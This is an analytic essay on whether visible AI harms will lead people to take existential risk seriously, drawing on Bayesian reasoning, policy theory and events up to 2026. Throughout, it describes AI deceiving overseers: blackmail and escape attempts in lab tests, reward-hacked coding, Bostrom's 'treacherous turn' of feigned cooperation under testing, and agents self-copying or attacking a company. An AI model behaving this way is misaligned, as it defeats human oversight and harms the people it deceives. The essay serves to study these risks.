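# Will visible harms from AI lead people to take existential risk from AI seriously within a few years?

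## What the prediction says and how it can be tested

Some people expect visible harm from AI to lead the public, experts and governments to take seriously the risk that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. They expect this to happen within a few years, early enough to matter.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to existential catastrophe. One is accident or misuse, for instance if AI helped a small group build a lethal new pathogen. The other is a very capable AI system pursuing aims that clash with human interests. The argument for worrying about such a system is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, and that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any aim. A system with a slightly wrong aim is therefore likely to resist correction, and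 if it is far more capable than its makers, it may succeed. Nobody has seen this happen in full, and nobody would be in a position to learn from it afterwards, so people have to judge the danger from arguments and from smaller events that resemble some part of it.

The idea that smaller disasters will persuade people is at least a decade old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended an early survey of the field, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), by suggesting that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might increase support for preventing existential risk. He called this "the worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated" and thought it had a real chance of happening over several decades. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build advanced AI, lists a "Chernobyl moment" for AI among the common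 predictions about that race. In an interview for Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts that the chief executive of one AI company expects governments to step in only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regards that as the best case. The account is second-hand and Russell does not name the executive, but he repeated the point about disaster and regulation at a summit in Delhi, according to NDTV.

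People in the field use "warning shot" to mean a harmful or alarming event, short of an existential catastrophe, that could lead people to act against the larger risk. Not everyone expects warning shots to have that effect, and the best-known denial is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there is "no fire alarm" for human-level AI. Grace (2021) restates this as the claim that no future development will make the danger so obvious that everyone knows everyone else sees it too, and people are no longer embarrassed to show alarm.

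### Three claims in one

The prediction combines three claims, any of which could fail. The first is that AI will cause visible harm and people will recognise AI as the cause. The second is that this harm, rather than something else happening at the same time, will change their view of existential risk. The third is that the change will come before transformative AI does. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the prediction about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so a person can find every claim plausible and still think the prediction will probably fail.

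The claim about visibility is now the least contested. By August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to a book about AI extinction, already listed AI models that cheated on coding problems, chatbots that fed vulnerable users' delusions, and systems that attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. The agent incidents of 2026 have added more examples. The dispute is about the other two links, and it is hard to follow unless the terms are defined.

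An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. This is close to Bostrom's definition. It includes lasting loss of control to AI, even if nobody dies, but excludes most of what newspapers call a catastrophe. To show how unusual this category is, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because only extinction prevents all future generations. If Parfit was right about most people, that is a problem for the prediction, because someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the 99% war has little reason to treat it as a separate kind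 of risk, whatever smaller disasters happen first.

People often use "existential" more loosely than the definition. Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and proponents switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". They propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the AI debate is about that. The choice of definition affects any test of the prediction. A poll question about the end of the human race misses respondents who expect humanity to survive under the control of machines. A politician's remark that a wave of fraud is an "existential threat" to banking is not evidence for the prediction.

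Near-term AI risk, or present harm, is harm caused by AI systems that exist or are expected soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, gave privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons as examples. Examples now also include job loss, fraud, cyberattacks, harm to chatbot users, and unauthorised actions by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction). Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the label because, they argued, "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how soon the effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme they are.

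Their objection now looks stronger. In September 2026 Semafor reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and end up safe, now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". On that view, existential risk no longer differs from present harm in timing, but it still differs in certainty and extremity. The prediction will come true only if seeing limited harms that have already happened leads people to take seriously an unlimited harm that has not.

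Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Because readers kept taking it to mean something milder, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser 2019) charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. In these charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars.

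Transformative AI is the deadline because systems on that scale are the ones that could plausibly end human control. But the deadline for influencing the outcome may be earlier. Muehlhauser notes that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to appear. If AI follows the same pattern, a public that takes the risk seriously only once the transformation is obvious will be too late to steer it.

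### Four meanings of "taken seriously"

A person can take a risk seriously in several senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Measure | What it covers | An observation that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Thinking the risk is real | More people give AI a sizeable chance of ending humanity or taking lasting control |
| Worry | Saying that one is concerned | More people tell a pollster that they are very concerned about this |
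| Priority | Ranking the risk above other issues | More voters name it as the most important problem facing the country |
| Costly action | Giving something up to reduce it | A government halts a profitable line of AI development for fear of losing control, and accepts the lost growth |

Believing that a catastrophe is likely is different from worrying about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine possible causes of human extinction was and, separately, how much each concerned them. An act of God ranked third for likelihood but only sixth for concern. Evidently, many people think God may end the world but don't worry much about it. Someone could also think an AI catastrophe improbable and still dread it.

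To measure how much priority people give AI risk, a survey has to compare it with other issues, and many surveys don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a study at Harvard University in which 89 people filled in the same questionnaire before and after a talk and discussion on human extinction from AI. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, though their median estimate of the risk, if AI development went on unimpeded, was 50%. These people had chosen to attend the event, so the figures don't indicate what the public thinks. The study does show how easily a question like this can get near-universal agreement, since people can call something *a* priority without ranking it above anything else. Political effects depend on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a person's thinking and voting when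 it competes with other issues.

Action that requires sacrifice differs most from the other signs that people take the risk seriously. In April 2023 most YouGov respondents supported a six-month pause on some AI development, but they could say so without giving anything up. People with far more at stake can also believe in the risk without acting on it. Russell told Noema that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but will do so only if everyone else agrees to.

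*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a mathematical reason to expect that developers can come to take the risk more seriously without changing their behaviour. In its model, two developers race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, while a disaster would hit both of them, whoever caused it. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. A developer can come to believe that a disaster would be much worse and still deploy at the same time. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, and real races may be less stark.

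### How attention rose and fell before 2026

In the 2010s existential risk from AI was a minority concern within universities and barely a concern outside them. In 2012 Bostrom compared counts of academic papers in the Scopus database and found it striking how few were about existential risks of any kind compared with less important topics. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, warned that AI systems might outwit markets and political leaders. Brookings cites this warning to show that the worry predates the chatbots. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, which was a costly action of a kind, though by only one funder.

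Most AI researchers who spoke publicly about existential risk from AI were unimpressed by the concern. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe two hostile camps by the end of the decade. One thought long-term concerns were a distraction from real problems, and the other thought those concerns far outweighed everything else. They also observe that the camps often failed to address each other's arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never required it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

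OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year heads of government were discussing existential risk from AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI systems. More than 1,000 technology leaders soon signed it. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, left Google so that he could speak freely. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said he largely shared Hinton's concerns, which chatbots such as ChatGPT had prompted. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the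 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The letter asked for a sacrifice, and Hinton refused to sign it. Fortune (2023) reported his view that if Americans stopped, people in China would not. The one-sentence statement set no specific goal, and nearly all the leading figures signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was partly meant to create common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The list of signatures went some way towards creating that common knowledge without a disaster, although Yudkowsky had said no event would create it.

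Even critics agreed that 2023 was "the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream", as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, pointing to mentions by Downing Street and the White House. Neither they nor the journal *Nature* welcomed the change. A *Nature* editorial that summer concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and rebuts. The editorial's underlying complaint is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people should not care about both, as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had urged in the press release for the statement.

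If visible harms and existential risk compete for a fixed amount of attention, a series of visible harms could make existential risk a lower priority, contrary to the prediction.

Government attention to existential risk from AI peaked in November 2023, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The retreat began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The state legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom said he objected to its design, so the veto did not simply express disbelief in the risk. The Paris summit in February 2025 was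 a clearer sign of retreat. It had replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. Brookings describes policymakers there as moving away from existential risk and inclined to dismiss it as overblown and speculative.

There was a partial revival in late 2025. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In October the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

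Yudkowsky and Soares did not think that harm from AI had persuaded people to take existential risk seriously. *Will there be warning shots?* recalls that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By 2025 researchers had seen both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They acknowledge that this was partly because the escape attempts were rare and came from contrived laboratory set-ups. Their account is the judgement of two advocates and not a measurement, but they had every reason to want such warnings to persuade people.

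The 2023 rise in concern followed a new capability and a series of expert statements, not a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues give broadly the same account, in which ChatGPT drew interest and investment into AI, and the faster development led to more concern. They offer this as a simpler explanation than its rivals but don't test it. The order of events fits, though, and there was no large AI accident in those months that could explain the rise instead. Among governments, the rise partly reversed in the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits, while AI systems grew more capable.

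### What would count for and against

This history suggests the main alternative to the prediction, which is that people's views of existential risk depend on what AI can do and what prominent experts say about it, not on visible harms. AI capabilities, expert warnings and harms have all grown since 2023, so a rise in concern in opinion polls would fit either explanation.

The strength of evidence can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose belief in the risk climbs slowly over three years, and this had an 80% chance if harms drive opinion and a 75% chance if capability and experts do. The ratio is about 1.07, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should barely change their mind. Now suppose belief jumps in the weeks after a serious accident,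 mainly among people who heard about it, with no major model release or open letter in between. If this had a 60% chance under the first hypothesis and 15% under the second, the ratio is 4, and the same person should now give the first hypothesis an 80% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but real evidence on this question varies in strength by about that much.

The strongest evidence for the prediction would be cases where harm comes first and the rival causes are absent. The evidence would be stronger still if people who changed their minds named the harm as their reason, and if the change lasted longer than the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Laws are better evidence if they restrict the development of more powerful systems. If a chatbot contributes to a teenager's death and legislators respond by requiring age checks, they have taken the death seriously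 but may have no view about extinction.

Several outcomes would count against the prediction. A large harm that everyone blames on AI might raise worry about jobs or fraud without changing belief in existential risk. Belief and worry might both rise without anyone giving anything up to reduce the danger, in which case the prediction would be right only about opinion. A disaster might also speed up AI development. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines a terrorist making a bioweapon with AI, and AI companies then asking for freedom to rush ahead with a better AI for pandemic defence.

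Weak reactions to small harms are harder to interpret. The executive in Russell's story spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so a weak reaction to a laboratory test does not refute him. But anyone who has not said beforehand how bad an event would need to be can use the same defence after every event, however bad. Sceptics of existential risk also need to say what would change their minds, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* at least raises the question of what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to stop being purely hypothetical. If neither side names an event in advance, each can interpret the next one as confirming what it already thought.

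## Arguments about whether smaller AI disasters change minds

A harm is evidence of existential risk only if it was more likely to happen in a world where the risk is high than in one where it is low. Many harms don't meet this condition. Criminals would use chatbots to write fraudulent emails whether or not a later AI system would escape human control, so even a huge wave of fraud should barely change a person's estimate of the risk of extinction. An AI agent that hid its actions from its developers and copied itself to outside computers would be evidence of existential risk, because that ought to be rare if AI systems are easy to control.

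### How far a harm should move someone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is on course to escape human control for good, which is odds of 1 to 19. To update on a new event, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back into a probability. A ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 35%. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

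| Event | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot feeds a user's delusions, against its developer's instructions | 1.5 | About 7% |
| An agent deceives its developers and copies itself to outside computers | 10 | About 35% |
| Developers catch a failure and fix it | 0.5 | About 2.6% |

Much of the disagreement about warning shots is over what ratio to give an event. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment. One person thinks this happened because training doesn't reliably give AI systems the aims that developers intend, and gives the event a ratio of 10. Another thinks the developer set up the test carelessly, and gives it a ratio of 1.5. The first person ends up at 35% and the second at 7%, even if they agree about what happened.

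Small harms could add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Ten separate events, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would take the same person from 5% to about 75%. But if all ten come from one flaw in how companies train chatbots, people learn almost nothing from the tenth that they didn't learn from the first.

An event that people expected anyway should also change their minds very little. Suppose a harm has a 90% chance of happening if existential risk from AI is high and a 60% chance if it is low. Someone who starts with a 5% probability that the risk is high should go up to about 7% if the harm happens and down to about 1.3% if it doesn't, which is a bigger change in the odds. Anyone who treats AI disasters as evidence of existential risk has to accept that years without a disaster are evidence against it.

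### Fixed failures and false confidence

Failures that developers catch and fix are a problem for the prediction that visible harms will make people take existential risk seriously, because companies fix failures all the time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines how such fixes could reassure people. AI gradually enters ordinary use and there are accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people come to believe that smarter AI is safer, and those who kept warning of disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Developers then build a far more capable system, test it in a sealed environment and find it cooperative. It cooperates because it understands that people are watching and that it is too weak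 to defy them, and it stops cooperating once it is strong enough. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

The people in Bostrom's story use the wrong likelihood ratio. Good behaviour from a weak system is mildly reassuring, since a weak system with bad aims would probably reveal them. But a system that can tell when people are testing it would behave well whatever its aims, so a clean test has a ratio close to 1. Someone who keeps applying a ratio of 0.5 will lower their estimate of the chance that the system has bad aims from 5% to under 0.2% after five clean tests, even though the tests gave them almost no evidence.

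Confidence in a fix should depend on what the engineers did. If a developer catches a model lying and penalises lies in training, the model may learn not to lie or only to avoid lies that the developer can detect, and later tests may not show which. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this kind of repair with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. AI companies mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. On this account, a fix like NASA's deserves a ratio well below 1, while retraining deserves one much closer to 1.

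Some people reply by comparing AI with aviation. They argue that planes became safe because investigators studied real crashes in detail, and that engineers can learn things from a real AI failure that they would never have found in theory. An accident could then reduce the danger even if it persuaded nobody. This works only if engineers can diagnose the failures and the failures stay small while they learn.

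Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks the term "warning shot" is "viciously circular", because people apply it only to events that have already convinced them. His example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern argues that early failures will nearly always look like this, because weak systems make clumsy attempts. Since nothing terrible follows, people can conclude either that they had a narrow escape or that the danger was never serious.

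Whether clearer warnings will come depends partly on how AI capabilities develop. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would not give a warning, because it would not make a move that it expected to fail. Nor is there reason to expect weaker systems to cause proportionally smaller disasters. But AI systems' abilities are very uneven. A system might be able to break into computers but badly misjudge its chances of getting away with it. Companies also replace models every few months. A model with aims of its own might expect its developers to retrain it before it is strong enough to win, which would give it a reason to try early. These considerations make visible, failed attempts more likely than Bostrom's story suggests. The warnings would probably come from systems that judge their chances badly, and could stop when systems get better at it.

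### Harms as part of the danger

Present harms from AI could also help cause an existential catastrophe. If so, people would have reason to connect the two even if the harms were poor evidence about rogue AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the concept of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

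They describe several ways that AI that existed in 2022 could add to existential risk. The AI that social media companies use to choose what people see favours posts that provoke anger. This spreads false claims and makes politicians less willing to compromise, so a country responds worse to a pandemic or to climate change. AI surveillance makes it easier for a government to hold power indefinitely, and a stable worldwide autocracy would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. A race between states to develop AI could raise the chance of nuclear war and take money and attention away from other dangers. It could also lead developers to cut corners on safety, which would matter most if they were close to building human-level general AI.

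Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how such harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact over time, weakening economies, democratic institutions and trust until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job displacement.

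Kasirzadeh argues against separating existential risk from the harms of existing AI. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of those harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, someone who worries about disinformation is already worrying about a contributor to existential risk, even if they don't see it that way. That would also weaken the distraction hypothesis, because work on present harms and work on existential risk would overlap.

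The obvious objection is that these arguments have little to do with misaligned superintelligence. A person could accept everything in both papers, still think a rogue AI takeover is a fantasy, and want different policies from someone who fears one. Privacy law and rules for social media might slow the erosion that Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little to stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. Both routes to existential catastrophe are also hard to assess. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make their point about autocracy without estimating how likely it is, and mostly set aside the benefits of AI, including its uses against other existential risks. The accumulative hypothesis requires a permanent collapse, but societies have often rebuilt failed institutions.

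Racing is the exception. An incident in which a developer skipped safety checks to beat a rival should concern both people who worry about rogue AI and people who worry about a slow decline, because it would be evidence about how developers are likely to treat more dangerous systems.

Visible harms may also fail to change minds if a catastrophe builds up through many tolerable harms, because there may be no single moment when people notice it. Kasirzadeh compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water. In her account, the dramatic event comes at the end, when it is too late to act.

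### How events reach governments

An event can change what people do without telling them anything new. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of its writer, who knew his habits were unhealthy but ignored the risk until a routine blood test showed high levels of fat in his blood. He says the result didn't change what he knew, but it made the future feel real, and he changed his habits almost at once. Of the four measures, his belief stayed the same, while priority and action changed.

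Political scientists have long studied how events can push a problem up the public agenda. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes such events as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm, or suggest that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of them at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to manage the news first.

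The part about greater harm nearly defines a warning shot. AI incidents fit the part about timing less well, because a company that finds its own agent misbehaving may know for weeks before anyone else does. The company also holds most of the records outsiders would need to check its account.

Birkland also emphasised how groups respond to an event. Those that want change use it to recruit supporters and press their case, while those that benefit from existing policy try to limit its influence, for instance by calling it a freak accident. An event in a field with few organised advocates may produce sympathy and emergency aid without much change in policy. So the effect of an AI disaster would depend heavily on which groups were ready to explain it.

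John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when the three come together and briefly open a "policy window". A disaster adds to the stream of problems, but it can't by itself produce a workable law or a government willing to pass one. By contrast, the sponsors of California's SB 1047 had written a policy and won over the legislature but had no disaster to point to, and the governor vetoed the bill.

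The policy adopted after a disaster may have little to do with it. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. The supplement presents this as grounds for cautious hope, since politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor disaster caused by a much weaker AI to get their ban. But politicians who want a larger budget for military AI could use the same disaster to argue for it.

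Public concern after a disaster can also fade. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know of a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are at first confident that society can solve the problem quickly. As people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices, they lose interest, and another issue replaces it. Downs thought this was most likely when a minority suffers from the problem while the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI fits that description well so far. He also noted that agencies and programmes created while concern is high often survive after it fades.

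All three theories are mainly about attention, and none gives a reason to expect attention to follow the strength of the evidence. A laboratory finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 may interest only specialists, while a frightening accident with a ratio near 1 may lead to a law.

### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In mid-2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to the race for superintelligence proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, and it has to come early enough for people to respond. It has to be visceral, and sudden enough that people don't get used to it gradually. It also has to be unexpected, because people rarely rethink their views over something they had predicted. People have to attribute the event to AI, and their perception matters more than the truth. It has to produce a backlash against further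 AI development, whereas some disasters would produce enthusiasm for it. Finally, a policy response has to be available, with well-placed people arguing for it.

A pandemic that someone started with AI help would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but the researchers think it would probably be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began, and a pathogen designed with AI help might carry no sign of it. The attacker's conversations with the model could be evidence, but only if the company that ran it had kept them and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could also split the work among several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. Even if investigators established the link, there might be little backlash against AI, since governments would want its help finding vaccines. The pandemic could also occupy governments for years while AI development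 continued.

Military uses of AI are also unlikely to change minds about existential risk, but for different reasons. The Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces began developing in 2017, combines data from many sensors and helps select targets. An estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Much of what it does is secret and its abilities have grown gradually, so there has been no single moment to shock outsiders. Officers who see AI speed up their work tend to want more of it, and would want it even more if an enemy had equal technology. Footage of an armed robot confronting a crowd would be more disturbing, but people might blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer rather than the companies that develop AI. An army can also defend its robots by saying that they save soldiers' lives.

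An attack on power, water or fuel supplies comes closer to meeting the conditions. It would disrupt daily life, and investigators may be able to identify an AI agent by its speed. The researchers compare two earlier attacks that did not rely on AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside computer security remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The disruption people felt drew more attention than the attackers' technical skill. An AI attack of this kind would still fall short on surprise, because people have expected one for years, and on backlash, because companies can argue that only better AI will stop hackers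 who use AI.

The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that gets an adequate response, and that governments should act now. That conclusion suits people who already want a halt, and the researchers' grades are based on judgement rather than measurement. They also count a response as effective only if it restrains AI development enough to reduce existential risk. A disaster could change public belief without prompting anything close to that response.

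They left other kinds of event for later work, including job loss, conflict between great powers over AI, and AI systems that act on their own outside human control. Leaving out autonomous systems matters most, because an attack by one would have the highest likelihood ratio. Nobody would have to argue over whether AI was involved, and the harm would resemble the existential risk that people are supposed to infer from it. Such an attack could still fail to be visceral. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the event was closer to the textbook warning than any pandemic would be, but it caused no deaths or petrol queues.

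### Who expects warnings to work

The best-known sceptical argument is Soares (2022), *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, which treats the aftermath of COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021 Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urged colleagues to do everything they could to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly, as practice for AI. He told them that if the world couldn't agree straight after a pandemic to ban "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more lethal or more contagious, it wouldn't agree to restrain AI. He thought the ban would be much easier because few researchers do this work and governments often pay for it, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. By October 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban, and he concluded that people who count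 on governments to act after a warning shot need to explain why governments would do better next time.

Soares considered the reply that sensible advisers were too junior in 2020 and would have more influence twenty years later. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that such advisers have much effect. One objection from readers of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* was that a single failure is limited evidence, because governments are large and erratic and can fail at an easy task yet succeed at a harder one. Several readers named cases in which governments did act, including the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking. A reader in Britain had found it surprisingly easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Another suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down even if no law changed.

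A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than anything on the list of successes, so governments would have to do better than they have before. That reply supports the view that a warning shot would not solve the problem, but it leaves open whether one would get people to take the problem seriously.

Soares's test case has also changed since he wrote. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, an essay for a group that campaigns against dangerous gain-of-function research, reports that President Trump issued an executive order on such work after thirteen years of effort by its critics, and that European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. This is a partial counterexample to Soares's argument. It fits Kingdon's account better than the idea that disasters change minds, because the order came years after the pandemic began and followed a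 change of government.

A campaigner who founded an American group calling for a pause in AI development thinks events can change minds, but only when people are ready to interpret them. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and the relatives of a prominent patient suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some of those who hear the truth start debating end-of-life care.

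Her example of an event that worked as a warning is the release of ChatGPT, which harmed nobody. She had long thought about what it would mean for a machine to master language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she completely revised her view of how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Within months she had left her career in another field. This helps explain how a warning can meet the condition of being unexpected even for someone who has already thought about the subject. People need some prior idea of what AI can't do, or what its makers can prevent, so that an event can prove it wrong. Without one, they may be startled and still not know what to conclude.

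If she is right, visible harm is only part of the cause, and much of the persuasion comes from advocates' earlier work. One test is whether belief in existential risk rises much more after an incident among people who had already heard the arguments for it than among people who had only heard about the incident. Critics reply that she understates how much timing matters. Research on policymaking finds that policy changes little for long periods and then shifts suddenly, so advocates might do better to save some money and staff for the moment after a shock than to spend everything on steady persuasion. She agrees that some moments matter more than others, but says nobody can exploit them without the groundwork.

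On a more hopeful view, society would correct itself as failures get worse. After people stop an AI system that has stolen money or seized control of some infrastructure, companies would recall products, legislatures would pass laws, and engineers would adopt stricter standards. A frightening enough failure might lead to an international ban that looked impossible a year earlier. This could work even if nobody accepted an abstract argument about extinction, as long as people kept responding to each failure in ways that made the next one less likely or less severe.

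Correcting course after smaller disasters takes time, and it works best if capabilities grow gradually. If AI systems start to do most of the work of improving AI, a response that takes a legislature three years may arrive several generations of models too late. Correction also depends on people seeing the failures, and Bostrom's argument gives reason to doubt that more capable systems will fail visibly. Competition may prevent correction even when everyone understands the problem, since a company that pays for a safer system loses business to a reckless one unless some authority holds both to the same rule.

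Krueger, an AI researcher, rejects the premise that people need a disaster before they take the risk seriously. In his 2026 essay *Warning Shots: A Theory*, he argues that the usual comparisons with other disasters mislead because most disasters leave politicians safe. A minister can wait for a bridge to collapse before paying for inspections, but a loss of control over AI could kill the minister too, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. Krueger expects leaders who grasp this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. He thinks the main obstacle is that people aren't paying attention or have heard misleading accounts, and that public statements, job losses and minor incidents can all help. He says concern has grown throughout the fifteen or more years he has followed the issue, and very quickly since the start of 2026.

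Concern rose in 2023 without a disaster, which gives Krueger's argument some support. One reader objected that most people hold beliefs like these for emotional reasons and change them when something visceral happens, but added that a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real catastrophe. Krueger's argument also starts with leaders who already believe they are in danger, so it explains why they would act on that belief but doesn't explain what would convince them of it.

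His main precedent is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. They could not agree on the terms, and both went on building bombs.

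## What happened after disasters and near misses in other fields

The history of nuclear weapons supports Krueger less than it first seems to, because both governments offered to disarm only after American bombs had destroyed two cities. Smaller events might also have made a larger danger credible for asteroids, nuclear power, pandemics and climate change. In all five cases, it matters whether people came to take the larger danger seriously or only the harm they had seen, and how long governments took to make binding rules or spend money.

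### Nuclear weapons

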